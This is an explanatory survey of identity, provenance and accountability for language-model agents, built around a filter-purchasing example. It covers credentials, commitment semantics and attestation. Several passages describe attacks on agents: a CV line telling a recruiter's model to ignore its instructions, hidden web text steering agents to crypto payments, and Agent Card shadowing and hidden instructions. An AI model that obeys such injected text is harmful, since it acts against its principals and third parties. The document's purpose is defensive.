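# Trust, provenance and accountability for autonomous agents built on language models

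## What an outsider needs to know about an agent

An AI agent is software built on a large language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools with limited human supervision. The language model is a program trained to continue a text. The tools are ordinary software, such as a browser, a payment service or a code editor, and sometimes other agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines agents in much the same way. Researchers have built software agents for decades, but most of the older ones did one narrow job. Agents built on language models attempt almost any task a person can describe, and people now use them to buy goods, write programs and hire other agents.

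An agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also uses this word for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. A relying party is whoever must decide whether to accept an agent's request, statement or work, such as a shop that receives an order from an agent or a software project that receives code from one. A firm can be both a principal and a relying party, since a principal whose agent hires a second agent has to decide how far to rely on what the second agent returns.

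This decision is fairly easy inside one company, because the company runs every agent and can look up what each one did. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish this case from shared platforms, where participants accept common rules, and from open environments, where no central authority governs and strangers distrust each other by default. In mid-2026 they found that most companies still kept their agents in-house or tightly scripted. But customers had begun to send their own agents to customer-facing services, so a firm may already be dealing with unknown agents without having chosen to. Booth and colleagues begin with enterprises, which have more control over their own agents and can see more of what they do, and leave external agents from untrusted sources out of their first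 project.

### An order for forty air filters

Suppose a clinic manager asks a purchasing agent to buy 40 air filters for at most $2,000. The purchasing agent delegates the search to another firm's agent. Two suppliers sell a suitable filter, supplier A for $48 and supplier B for $41. Supplier A falsely states on its product page that B has recalled its filter. The search agent passes the recall on as a finding, so the purchasing agent rules out B and buys the 40 filters from A for $1,920 instead of from B for $1,640.

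The clinic got working filters for less than its limit but paid $280 too much. B lost a sale because of a recall that never happened. Nobody stole a password or broke into a computer, and both agents did more or less what their operators built them to do.

### How one run works

Reid and colleagues describe an agent's work as a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The language model does the planning. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model as input.

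In the purchasing agent's loop, the harness might first assemble a text from the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, a list of tools and any notes the agent has stored from earlier orders (its memory). The model continues this text with a request to the search agent. The harness sends the request and adds the reply to the end of the text. The model then processes the whole text again, which now includes the supposed recall, and continues it with an order to supplier A. The text the model processes at each step is its context. By the last step, the context contains words from the developer, the manager, the search firm, supplier A and the agent itself, all in one sequence.

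A language model's basic design does not record who wrote each part of its context. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that the model passes all of it through the same mechanism, with no built-in distinction between instructions, data and background. Developers try to add the distinction by labelling each passage with its role, such as user or tool, and training the model to rank the roles. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command", which gives instructions authority levels so that the model can resolve conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions inside tool results, documents, search results and the output of its own sub-agents as information rather than as commands.

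Such labels are useful but do not create a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). One reason is that a model also infers the speaker from a passage's style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of four models to estimate which role each model assigns to text. When they labelled user-style text as tool output, the classifiers still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the model represented it as the user's. The four models were mid-sized, and the largest commercial ones may do better.

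Models pick up something about the source of a text. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares the internal states of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts. A standard measure of the distance between the two groups rises from about 0.61 at the model's input to about 0.91 a quarter of the way through its layers, then falls steadily towards the output, so the model partly loses the separation before it produces an answer. Some of the distance may reflect differences in wording between the two collections rather than their source.

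Models can confuse a user's own words with pasted text even when nobody is trying to trick them. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which a user asks for an edit, pastes a text and then types a casual remark on the next line. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text. One turned a user's aside about a bad night's sleep into part of the technical question it was revising. The rates ranged from 7.7% to 66.7%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 19.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 29.3% and GPT-5.6-sol at 32.0%. Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly help any model. Explicit markers around the pasted text lowered the rates for those three to 2.0%, 3.0% and 11.7%, and adding an instruction to leave out everything outside the markers lowered all three to zero. This suggests that the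 stronger models can mostly keep to the boundary when somebody knows where it is and states it, at least with harmless text.

In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an agent will read, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. Databases have a similar weakness, which programmers can fix by passing commands and data separately. David C doubts that language models can ever be fixed as completely, because they only predict the next piece of text, and he advises developers to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*,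 reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments.

Supplier A's page, by contrast, contains a false statement but no command, so a program that caught every injected instruction would still let it through. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes this pattern, in which a lawful publisher, under its own name, changes an agent's choice with a single false claim about a competitor. Defences that check the text's origin accept the claim because the channel is legitimate. Those that check its influence on the agent accept it because evidence is supposed to influence a choice, and those that check whether the action fits the user's goal accept it because the agent is still trying to buy good filters at a fair price.

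### Five questions

Since the model keeps no dependable record of its sources, a relying party has to look for evidence outside the model. It has five things to find out:

1. Which agent is this?
2. On whose authority does it act?
3. Where did its information come from?
4. How reliable has it been?
5. Who answers for the result?

Existing frameworks divide these questions somewhat differently. Booth and colleagues treat identification, authorisation, delegation, logging and the tracking of data flows as separate areas of work, and do not list past conduct. Keeping the questions separate matters more than exactly how many there are, because an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

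An agent's identity is less simple than it sounds, because one model with one set of tools can serve thousands of people at once. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore refers to agent instances, each with its own user, history, tools and memory. Two instances of the same product may deserve quite different treatment. Supplier A learns very little about who is ordering from the product's name, and hardly more from a password that several agents share.

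Identifying an agent, even with certainty, does not establish what it is authorised to do. The search agent could prove that it belongs to the search firm and still have no right to spend the clinic's money. Reid and colleagues observe that an agent which receives a request from another agent tends to assume that somebody further up has approved it. If supplier A's ordering system made that assumption, it would accept an order from the search agent as readily as one from the purchasing agent.

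An agent's authority to act also doesn't guarantee that its information is true. The purchasing agent had permission to spend $2,000 and spent $1,920, but it chose its supplier because of a recall that did not exist. A check of its identity and budget would have found nothing wrong. An investigator could use a provenance graph, which links what an agent read to what it did, to trace the order back to A's page. The investigator would then know who made the claim, but would still have to find out whether it was true.

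An agent's reputation, computed from reports of its earlier work, is another kind of evidence. It gives some evidence of how the agent usually performs, but does not show whether a particular report is accurate. The clinic would have overpaid even if the search agent had delivered a thousand accurate reports before this one.

The last question arises because an agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be taken to court or pay damages. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate and a registry link a car to a driver. The identity need not be public. For example, an intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action. Reid and colleagues likewise want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions and for the guardrails around it. But a name alone does not settle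 who is responsible. Chan and colleagues note that the employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its actions and the company that employs them could all bear part of the responsibility. The filter order involves at least four organisations, as well as the individuals within them.

Each party's questions would depend on its position and on whether it asks them before the sale or after the overpayment is discovered.

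| Party | Before the sale | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic manager | How reliable has this purchasing agent been? | Where did the recall claim come from, and who answers for the $280? |
| Operator of the purchasing agent | Which agent is offering to search, and how reliable has it been? | Where did the search agent get its finding? |
| Search firm | Which agent is asking, and on whose authority does it commission a search? | Who answers for a report that repeated a false claim? |
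| Supplier A | Which agent is ordering, and on whose authority does it spend $1,920? | Who answers for the bill if the clinic disputes it? |
| Supplier B | Nothing, since it does not know of the order | Where did the claim about its filter come from, and who answers for the lost sale? |

Supplier A can get good answers to both of its questions before the sale and still cause the harm. Supplier B is worse off than anyone else in the table because it took no part in the exchange and will learn why it lost the sale only if somebody else kept a record and is willing to show it.

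### Hashes, signatures, keys and tokens

Many of the mechanisms that answer these questions rest on four tools, all of them older than today's language models.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, gives 64 characters whether the file is one line long or a whole film. The same file always yields the same hash, changing one comma yields a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Suppose the search agent stores the hash of A's page when it reads the page. Anyone who later has a copy can compute its hash and check whether the copy matches what the agent read. This works only if nobody has been able to replace the stored hash.

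A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer generates two linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to anyone who wants it. The signer computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*) from a message *m*, usually using the hash of *m*. Anyone can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*). The check succeeds if the holder of the matching private key signed exactly that message, and fails if even one character differs. For example, the clinic could sign an order for 40 air filters at no more than $2,000. If someone changed the limit to $20,000 in transit, supplier A would see the check fail without having to call the clinic.

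All this assumes that the signature scheme is sound and the private key has stayed private. Supplier A also needs some reason, beyond the mathematics, to believe that the public key belongs to the clinic. A valid signature shows who signed a statement, but not whether the statement is true. If Supplier A signed its notice about the recall, the signature would be valid even if the notice were false.

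An access token is a string that a service issues to a program, which presents it with later requests as proof of permission. The usual standard for issuing and delivering tokens is OAuth 2.0. According to Booth and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data, already relies on OAuth as its main method of authorising agents. A token can carry limits, such as orders of up to $2,000 placed before Friday, and the service can refuse anything beyond them. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires or the issuer cancels it. The limits apply only to the agent's actions, so a token for $2,000 allows an order for 40 filters at $48 each, whatever led the agent to choose them.

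## Statements that others can hold an agent to

A valid signature shows that supplier A made a statement, but not what A has committed to by making it or what a reader may conclude from it. Researchers worked on both problems long before agents used language models. Those who designed message languages for software agents started with an answer that no outsider could check.

### Messages defined by private beliefs

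KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, was the first widely used message language for agents. It came out of a project that DARPA, the US defence research agency, started around 1990. A KQML message has a label, such as "ask" or "tell", that fixes what kind of act it is, and a content, such as the price of a share, in any notation the two programs have in common. In *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999) say that the sender of a "tell" must believe the content and know that the receiver wants to know about it. Taken literally, this stops an agent from volunteering information, so they suggest a second label for that.

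The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body known as FIPA, took a similar route. In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) defines 22 kinds of message. For an agent *i* that informs an agent *j* of a statement φ, the definition reads:

Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that *i* believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that *j* believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that *j* leans one way without being certain. So the sender, *i*, must believe φ and must not believe that the receiver, *j*, already has a view on it. The sender hopes that *j* will come to believe φ, but under FIPA this depends on whether *j* trusts the sender to be sincere and reliable. The standard does not cover agents that choose to be insincere.

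Suppose supplier A had sent its recall claim to the search agent as a FIPA "inform". A would have broken the standard, because it did not believe the claim. But the search agent could not have detected this from the message, since a supplier that did believe the claim would have sent the same one.

Promises have a similar problem. FIPA defines "agree" as informing the other party that the sender intends to do something. If A agrees to deliver 40 filters to the clinic and never does, it has still complied with the standard as long as it intended to deliver when it sent the message, even though that intention is of no use to the clinic without the filters.

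*Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) presents the difficulty as a testing problem. Given a program and the definition of a message language, an examiner must determine whether every message the program sends follows the definition. If "inform" requires belief, the examiner must prove that the program believes what it sends. Wooldridge objected that nobody knew how to attribute the kind of beliefs and intentions FIPA uses to a program, so the examiner could not begin the proof. *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages* (Wooldridge, 2000) explains that a language has a verifiable meaning if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it.

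His own repair replaces belief with a technical notion of knowledge. A program's local state is its position in its code together with the contents of its memory. The program knows φ if φ is true in every state of the whole system where the program has that same local state. For example, a heating controller whose memory reads "cold" knows that the room is cold if the room can never be warm while the memory reads "cold". This gives a definite answer, but the examiner needs the program's code and a model of everything the program interacts with. Supplier A is unlikely to hand over the code, and nobody has such a model of the open web. For an agent built on a language model, the local state would also include billions of numerical weights and the whole context.

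### From intentions to commitments

In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh proposed defining a message by the public commitment it creates from one party to another, whatever the sender has in mind. *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Singh, 1999) compares this to an auction, where raising a hand counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid.

The usual notation for a commitment is C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). The debtor is committed to the creditor that if the condition holds, the result will hold too. Supplier A's offer to the clinic could read:

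C(supplier A, clinic, clinic pays $1,920 by Monday, A delivers 40 filters by Friday)

What happens next determines the state of the commitment.

| Event | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| A offers the filters on these terms | Created |
| The clinic pays $1,920 on Monday | Detached: A now owes the filters unconditionally |
| A delivers 40 filters on Thursday | Discharged |
| The clinic has paid, but by the end of Friday A has delivered only 31 | Violated |
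| Monday ends and the clinic has not paid | Expired, with nobody at fault |
| A withdraws the offer | Cancelled by the debtor |
| The clinic tells A that it need not deliver | Released by the creditor |

A could also deliver before being paid, since the definition doesn't require the condition to come before the result. In a later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh derives a simple test from this life cycle. An agent complies if no exchange ends with it as the debtor of a commitment that is detached but not discharged. An outsider can apply the test to A by checking a bank record and a delivery note.

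Either party can also transfer a commitment. A may delegate it to a distributor, who becomes the new debtor, and the clinic may assign it to another clinic, which becomes the new creditor. An offer would be worthless if A could cancel it after taking the money, so Singh adds commitments about commitments, for example that a seller who cancels must refund the buyer. He also includes a context, the organisation within which the commitment arises. eBay, for example, can penalise a seller who fails to ship.

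A commitment is not evidence of what its debtor wants. Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every ticket holder, yet it cannot have the goal of seating all of them. It expects some passengers to miss the flight and compensates those it cannot seat if too many turn up. So a relying party that has A's commitment still has to estimate whether A will keep it. The commitment adds an agreed standard for judging afterwards whether A kept it.

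Delivering filters is something A does, and Singh calls a commitment of this type practical. In a dialectical commitment, the debtor stakes a claim that something is the case. If A's recall notice counts as one, it reads:

C(supplier A, search firm, true, B has recalled its filter)

The condition is "true", so A is bound at once. When B shows that it never issued a recall, A is in violation, whether A lied or misread a news item. Under FIPA's definition, the dispute would have depended on what A believed.

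In the 1999 version, Singh attaches three commitments to "inform": that the content is true, that the sender believes it, and that the sender has reason to know it. The commitment to sincerity is still hard to check, and Singh concedes that a listener can usually detect a breach only indirectly, for instance when the sender contradicts itself. Holding a sender accountable depends mostly on the commitment to truth, which helps only where somebody can eventually establish the facts. That is easy for a product recall and much harder for a claim that a filter is "the best on the market".

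### What a listener may conclude

Holding A to its claim afterwards would not have saved the clinic $280 at the time. The purchasing agent needed a rule about what to believe when it read the claim, and research on computer security has produced such rules. In the early 1990s Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows, Butler Lampson and Gordon Plotkin devised a logic for deciding whether a computer should grant a request. Its basic formula is "A says s", where A is a person, a machine or a cryptographic key and s is a statement. Two more expressions connect speakers with one another and with the facts:

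- "K speaks for A" means that whatever K says, A says. For every s, (K says s) ⊃ (A says s), where ⊃ stands for "implies".
- "A controls s" means that if A says s, then s. It abbreviates (A says s) ⊃ s.

Let *r* be the statement that B has recalled its filter, and suppose A has signed its notice. The purchasing agent can then reason as follows.

1. The signature verifies under a public key K, which gives "K says r".
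2. The agent has good evidence that the key belongs to supplier A, so "K speaks for A". Together with the first step this gives "A says r".
3. To get from "A says r" to *r*, the agent needs "A controls r". The logic does not contain this premise. The relying party has to add it as a matter of policy.
4. The clinic has no reason to let one supplier settle facts about another's recalls, so it adds no such premise, and the reasoning stops at "A says r".

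If the agent accepted every claim as fact, it would have to accept both A's claim that B has recalled its filter and B's claim that it has not. The premise must therefore specify whose word the agent accepts on which statements. The clinic can sensibly accept that A controls the statement "A charges $48 for this filter", because A sets that price. For the recall, it might name B or a safety regulator. Faultless reasoning from a badly chosen premise will still produce a false belief, so the clinic's protection depends on how well its policy chooses premises.

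In the filter order, the claim also passed through the search agent. If the search agent had kept the attribution to supplier A, the purchasing agent would have received "Search says (A says r)". If the clinic trusts the search firm to report accurately what web pages contain, the purchasing agent can remove "Search says", which leaves "A says r" as before. But the search agent passed the recall on as its own finding, which gives "Search says r". If the clinic trusts the firm's findings about products in general, *r* now follows. Because the search agent left out "supplier A says", the claim was judged by the clinic's trust in the search firm instead of its trust in supplier A.

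Later systems turned these ideas into working policy languages. PolicyMaker, which researchers at AT&T presented in 1996, takes a request, a set of signed credentials and the relying party's own policy, and computes whether the policy allows the request. Three languages from Microsoft researchers record more explicitly who said what. Binder marks every imported statement with "says", which keeps it distinct from local statements. SecPAL adds "can say", which lets a relying party name who may assert what. One SecPAL rule quoted in *Standing, Not Truth* lets each *x* assert that *x* is a user, so each speaker has authority to make that statement only about itself. DKAL separates hearing a statement from knowing it. Under its first rule, when *q* says foo to *p*, "p does not learn foo. He learns only that q said foo", as its designers put it. To know foo itself, *p* needs a second rule, which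 expresses *p*'s trust in *q* on that matter.

### What carries over to language models

FIPA's language never spread to the open web. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, explain the change since then by comparing which part of each generation of systems determined meaning. In FIPA it was the agent platform, and in the Semantic Web, a project of the 2000s to make web pages readable by machines, it was annotations on the data. Present-day agents rely on the language model to interpret ordinary prose. This spares developers the enormous work of agreeing on vocabularies, but messages no longer carry the label that told a KQML or FIPA agent what kind of act each one was.

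Suppose A's sales agent writes, "Forty at $48, should be with you Friday." This might be an offer that binds A once the clinic accepts, a statement of the current price, or a forecast of when the courier will arrive. People in a trade settle such questions by convention. Singh points out that a stockbroker's quote is the last price at which a share traded, while a merchant's quote is usually an offer to sell. Such an offer may stand for 30 days between businesses, and perhaps for a minute for an airline ticket. Agents from different companies may not follow the same convention.

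Beliefs and intentions are no easier to verify in a language model than they were in older programs. One can ask the model what it intends, but its answer is only more text. *Standing, Not Truth* compares how gpt-oss:120b chose between two software packages in 72 cases, once by naming its choice in prose and once by calling an installation tool. The two choices differed in 26.4% of cases, so a party that had relied on the prose answer would have been wrong that often about which package the model chose to install. The prose answers and tool calls came from separate runs with different prompts, so the model may not have misreported anything.

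This favours commitments, which do not depend on the debtor's inner workings. A's commitment to deliver by Friday stays the same if A replaces its model on Wednesday. The logics of "says" also apply to these agents, as long as a program outside the model keeps track of who is speaking. Telling the model who is speaking may not be enough. In the same paper, labelling each product description as its publisher's own words did not make a false claim about a competitor any less effective.

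Both approaches, however, assume that the statement arrives in a structured form. Binder receives a signed record with separate fields for the speaker, the subject and the claim. An agent instead receives a paragraph, which has to be turned into a commitment or a "says" formula, today usually by another language model.

The tests in *Standing, Not Truth* show how this step can fail. One test compared dates in prose with dates in a software registry. When a sentence gave a limit, such as "nothing after March", the system found all 40 conflicts and raised one false alarm in 40 consistent cases. When a sentence gave a single date, as delivery terms often do, it found 25 of 40 conflicts and raised 21 false alarms, because it treated the name of a month as a particular day. In another test, two models searched 600 pairs of real product descriptions for claims about the competing product. One flagged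 six pairs and the other flagged four, with only two pairs in common. If A's agent and the clinic's agent each made their own record of an email exchange, they might well record different commitments and not discover the difference until after Friday.

A sensible precaution is to have the debtor, A, sign the structured version, so that the signed record binds A rather than the prose that led to it. A mistranslation could still go unnoticed, but A would have had the chance to object. Singh dismisses some engineers' worry that writing commitments down creates legal liabilities that plain messages would avoid, because an offer in English is already an offer and vagueness is a poor legal defence.

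Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, revives this kind of commitment for agents built on language models. The parties to a commitment are the people behind the agents, rather than the agents themselves, which may exist for only a few minutes. Each person keeps a ledger, a permanent record that agents can add to but not delete from. Routine updates need no reply, but both sides must sign a judgment that changes the state of an exchange. The commitment is then recorded in both ledgers, and any later agent of either person can pick it up. In the filter order, a new purchasing agent could chase a late delivery without having seen the original conversation. Liu uses a working version for the agents within his own system, but the exchange between two owners is still a design. He also reports that others are connecting commitment protocols to A2A, a standard through which agents delegate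 tasks to each other.

Liu measured how one leading model responded to answers from another AI system, some of them wrong, in 1,908 trials on 53 questions. When the model had no means of checking and the wrong answer came first, it adopted that answer in 54.2% of cases. When it had already committed to its own answer, it adopted the wrong one in 31.6%. With full means of checking, it adopted a wrong answer that came first in only 4.2%. Liu treats these results as exploratory, because a planned check on the model's use of tools failed, and the difference between 54.2% and 31.6% may partly reflect prompts of different lengths. The gap between 54.2% and 4.2% is much larger, and it suggests that a model that cannot check a claim will often accept it as fact because another system stated it. The trials did not test whether agents keep the commitments in their ledgers.

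## Credentials that identify an agent

A signed commitment binds supplier A only if the clinic knows whose key signed it. When the clinic's purchasing agent sends an order, supplier A likewise needs to identify the sender, which is often harder because many agents have no key or name of their own.

Suppose the clinic manager gives the agent her password for A's ordering site. The agent logs in as her, and A's log records that she ordered 40 filters at 2:02 pm. If she later denies approving the order, no one can tell from the log whether she, the agent or a thief with her password placed it. According to NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, people now commonly give agents their personal and work passwords. This practice undermines non-repudiation, which means that a party cannot credibly deny an action recorded under its name. Payments and the exchange of health records depend on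 non-repudiation.

Developers often give an agent an API key, a fixed string that a service accepts as proof of permission. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and NIST warns that developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A key may stay valid for years even if the agent runs for only five minutes. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% use shared API keys. If five agents share a key, the service cannot identify which one misbehaved, or block one without blocking all five.

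### From issue to revocation

The alternative is to give the agent its own credential, a signed statement about the agent that a relying party can check. A credential usually goes through four steps.

1. **Issuing.** The operator generates a key pair for the agent. An issuer checks whatever it is going to vouch for, for example that the operator controls a certain web domain. It then signs a statement that links the agent's public key to that domain until a set date.
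2. **Presenting.** The agent sends the credential to supplier A and also signs the order, or a random number that A has just chosen, with its private key. A thief who copied only the credential could not do this.
3. **Checking.** Supplier A verifies both signatures and the dates, and looks up whether the issuer has cancelled the credential. It must also decide whether to take this issuer's word on this subject, which is the same choice of policy as the premise "A controls s" in the logic of "says".
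4. **Revoking.** If somebody steals the key or the operator retires the agent, the issuer cancels the credential.

Operators that already use OAuth tokens can add the protection in the second step. NIST points to an extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a key so that a stolen token is useless without the key.

Revocation is the hardest step because every relying party has to learn of it. An issuer can publish a list of cancelled credentials, but supplier A will keep accepting a stolen one until it next fetches the list. Issuers can avoid the list by making credentials expire quickly, for example within an hour, and refusing to renew a compromised one. This suits agents that run briefly, but the agents stop working if the issuer goes offline. Within a company, Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across many systems, could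 be used to revoke an agent's identity in all of them. It would not help an outside supplier that has no connection to those systems.

### Who vouches for what

Several kinds of credential follow this pattern. They differ mainly in who the issuer is and what it has checked.

**Workload identity** comes from company data centres, where thousands of programs have to identify each other. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each workload, or running program, a name such as spiffe://searchfirm.example/search-agent. When the search agent starts, a local service uses the operating system or cloud platform to look up which account the process runs under and which software package it came from. If these details match an entry the search firm's administrators made earlier, the service issues a short-lived certificate, so the agent never needs a stored password.

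Here the search firm vouches that the process is one of its own. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines for agent identity and rated only SPIFFE and a related effort, WIMSE, as ready for production. They add that a SPIFFE certificate authenticates "the container and not the content", so it does not guarantee what the process will do next. The certificate is also useful only to systems that trust the search firm's issuing service. The firm's own systems do, but supplier A has no particular reason to. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It builds on SPIFFE and OAuth for programs that work across several systems, and NIST still describes it as emerging.

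**Signed web requests** are meant for parties with no earlier relationship. Websites have long recognised automated visitors by the name a program declares, which anyone can copy, or by its network address, which may belong to a cloud company that rents it to many customers. Meunier and Major (2026) propose that agents sign their requests instead, in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft of the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group.

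Under this scheme, the operator of the purchasing agent publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent adds three headers to each request: the signature, a description of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the keys. Supplier A fetches the keys, verifies the signature and from then on recognises the agent by the address. If the operator replaces its keys, Supplier A still recognises the agent because the address stays the same.

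Whoever controls the web address vouches for the key. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that the holder of a key at that address signed the covered parts of the request, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. An operator with a bad record can also abandon its address and set up another.

A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. The minimum signature covers the name of the website and the address of the keys, so anyone who intercepted it could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. They do not require the signature to cover the body of the message, which is where an order would state "40 filters". If supplier A wants proof of the quantity, the agent has to add a hash of the body and sign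 that too. The draft also defines no way to revoke a key, so an operator whose key is stolen can only remove it from the published list and wait for each website's stored copy to expire, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's example.

Under the A2A standard for delegation between agents, an agent's operator publishes an **Agent Card**, a file that lists the agent's name, its skills and the address where other agents should send tasks. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that use these cards. In the first, called shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. In the second, the attacker hides instructions in a card's descriptions, which enter the context of any model that processes the card.

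A signature protects against changes to a genuine card. The signer first puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, so that the same content always produces the same hash. If the attacker then changes the address, the signature check fails. But the attacker can sign a copied card with its own key, so the purchasing agent's operator needs to know which key to expect from the search firm. Ghumare therefore separates verifying the signature from deciding whether to trust the organisation behind it. Even a valid signature doesn't verify the search firm's claims about itself, including any expertise in medical supplies. Many cards may not be signed at all, since specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists signatures as optional.

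**Verifiable Credentials** let a third party vouch for the agent or its operator. They are a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, often used with another W3C standard, decentralized identifiers. A decentralized identifier is a name, such as did:web:purchasing.example, that leads to a document containing its holder's public keys. Holders may keep the document on a website or record it on a blockchain. The identifier alone shows only that its holder controls a key. A Verifiable Credential adds a signed statement about the holder. For example, a business registry could state which company the identifier belongs to, and an auditor could state that the company's agent asks a person before spending more than $5,000.

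The agent can present both statements to any number of suppliers, and each supplier can verify them with the issuers' public keys. The W3C formats make such statements portable and hard to forge, but supplier A still needs an issuer that has checked the facts and that A trusts. Credentials from an auditor that A doesn't know give A about as much assurance as the agent's own word.

### Legal identity, properties and the ID that carries both

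Chan and colleagues distinguish three functions that these formats can serve. Identity binding links an agent to a legal person. Certification provides claims about the agent's properties or operation, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has or how it handles sensitive information. An agent ID identifies one instance and can carry the other two. In the example, the registry's statement is identity binding and the auditor's is certification. The ID would be a unique number for the instance that placed the order, with both statements attached.

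Supplier A could have any of these without the others. For example, it might know which instance placed an order but not whom to bill, or know the company but not what safeguards the company's agent has.

Of the three, certification seems the easiest to get wrong. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without performing any checks. They also cite evidence that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. No certifier can currently verify some claims, such as a useful bound on the chance that an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. Claims that are true when certified may also be out of date within months, so someone has to decide when each certificate expires.

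An agent ID would be most useful after something goes wrong. An OAuth token identifies an agent to a single service. If the purchasing agent malfunctioned and ordered the same 40 filters from three suppliers, the separate tokens it used would not show that one agent had placed all three orders. Such tokens also don't link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Chan and colleagues propose a shared ID partly for these cases.

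### Attesting to the code and the model

An auditor's certificate for software is of little use if the operator can run something else. Hardware attestation addresses this with a processor that contains a private key the operator cannot extract. In a typical scheme, the processor computes a hash of the agent's code as it loads, and of the model's weights if the operator has included them. It signs the hash together with a random number from supplier A, so that the operator cannot reuse an old report. Supplier A checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's public key to confirm that the chip is genuine, and compares the hash with the one the auditor published to confirm that the chip loaded the audited software.

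Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card, in which a developer describes a model's training and test results, gives no cryptographic assurance that a deployed model is the one described. They also note that anyone with the weights can run many copies, and that nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without tying it to hardware.

Even a perfect attestation would not have helped the clinic. The false recall entered the context after the software had loaded, so the processor would have reported the same hash whether the agent bought from A or from B. An injected instruction would also leave the hash unchanged. A model can also give different answers to the same input, so identical weights do not guarantee identical conduct. Attestation can support the claim that an operator is running version 3.2 with logging switched on, but it can support the claim that the agent chooses suppliers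 well only through tests of that version, which may not resemble the next order.

Many operators call a model over the internet instead of running it themselves. If the purchasing agent's operator attests only to its own harness, supplier A learns nothing about the weights on the model provider's computers, so the provider would have to attest to those too. Hardware companies have started to sell related products. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports on a platform that combines software controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring.

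### When an agent changes

If the operator replaces the purchasing agent's model on Wednesday, supplier A may or may not be dealing with the same agent on Thursday, depending on what "agent" refers to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identity of the trained model, of the configured agent (its instructions, tools and credentials) and of the running process. Each can change while the others stay the same, and most credentials identify only one of them.

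| Change | Address in a signed web request | SPIFFE name | Attested hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator replaces the model | Same | Usually the same | Different, if the hash covers the model |
| The operator rewrites the standing instructions | Same | Usually the same | Different, if the hash covers them |
| The agent stores a new memory | Same | Same | Usually the same |
| The operator starts a second copy | Same | Usually the same, with a new key | Same |

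The changes that matter to a relying party depend on why it wants to identify the agent. Supplier A needs to know the company to send a bill, so a new model makes no difference. But the clinic may be relying on a three-year record of good purchases, most of them made when the agent ran on a model that has since been replaced. If a copy of the agent is sending the same order every minute, the operator needs to find that copy among perhaps thousands and stop it without stopping the rest.

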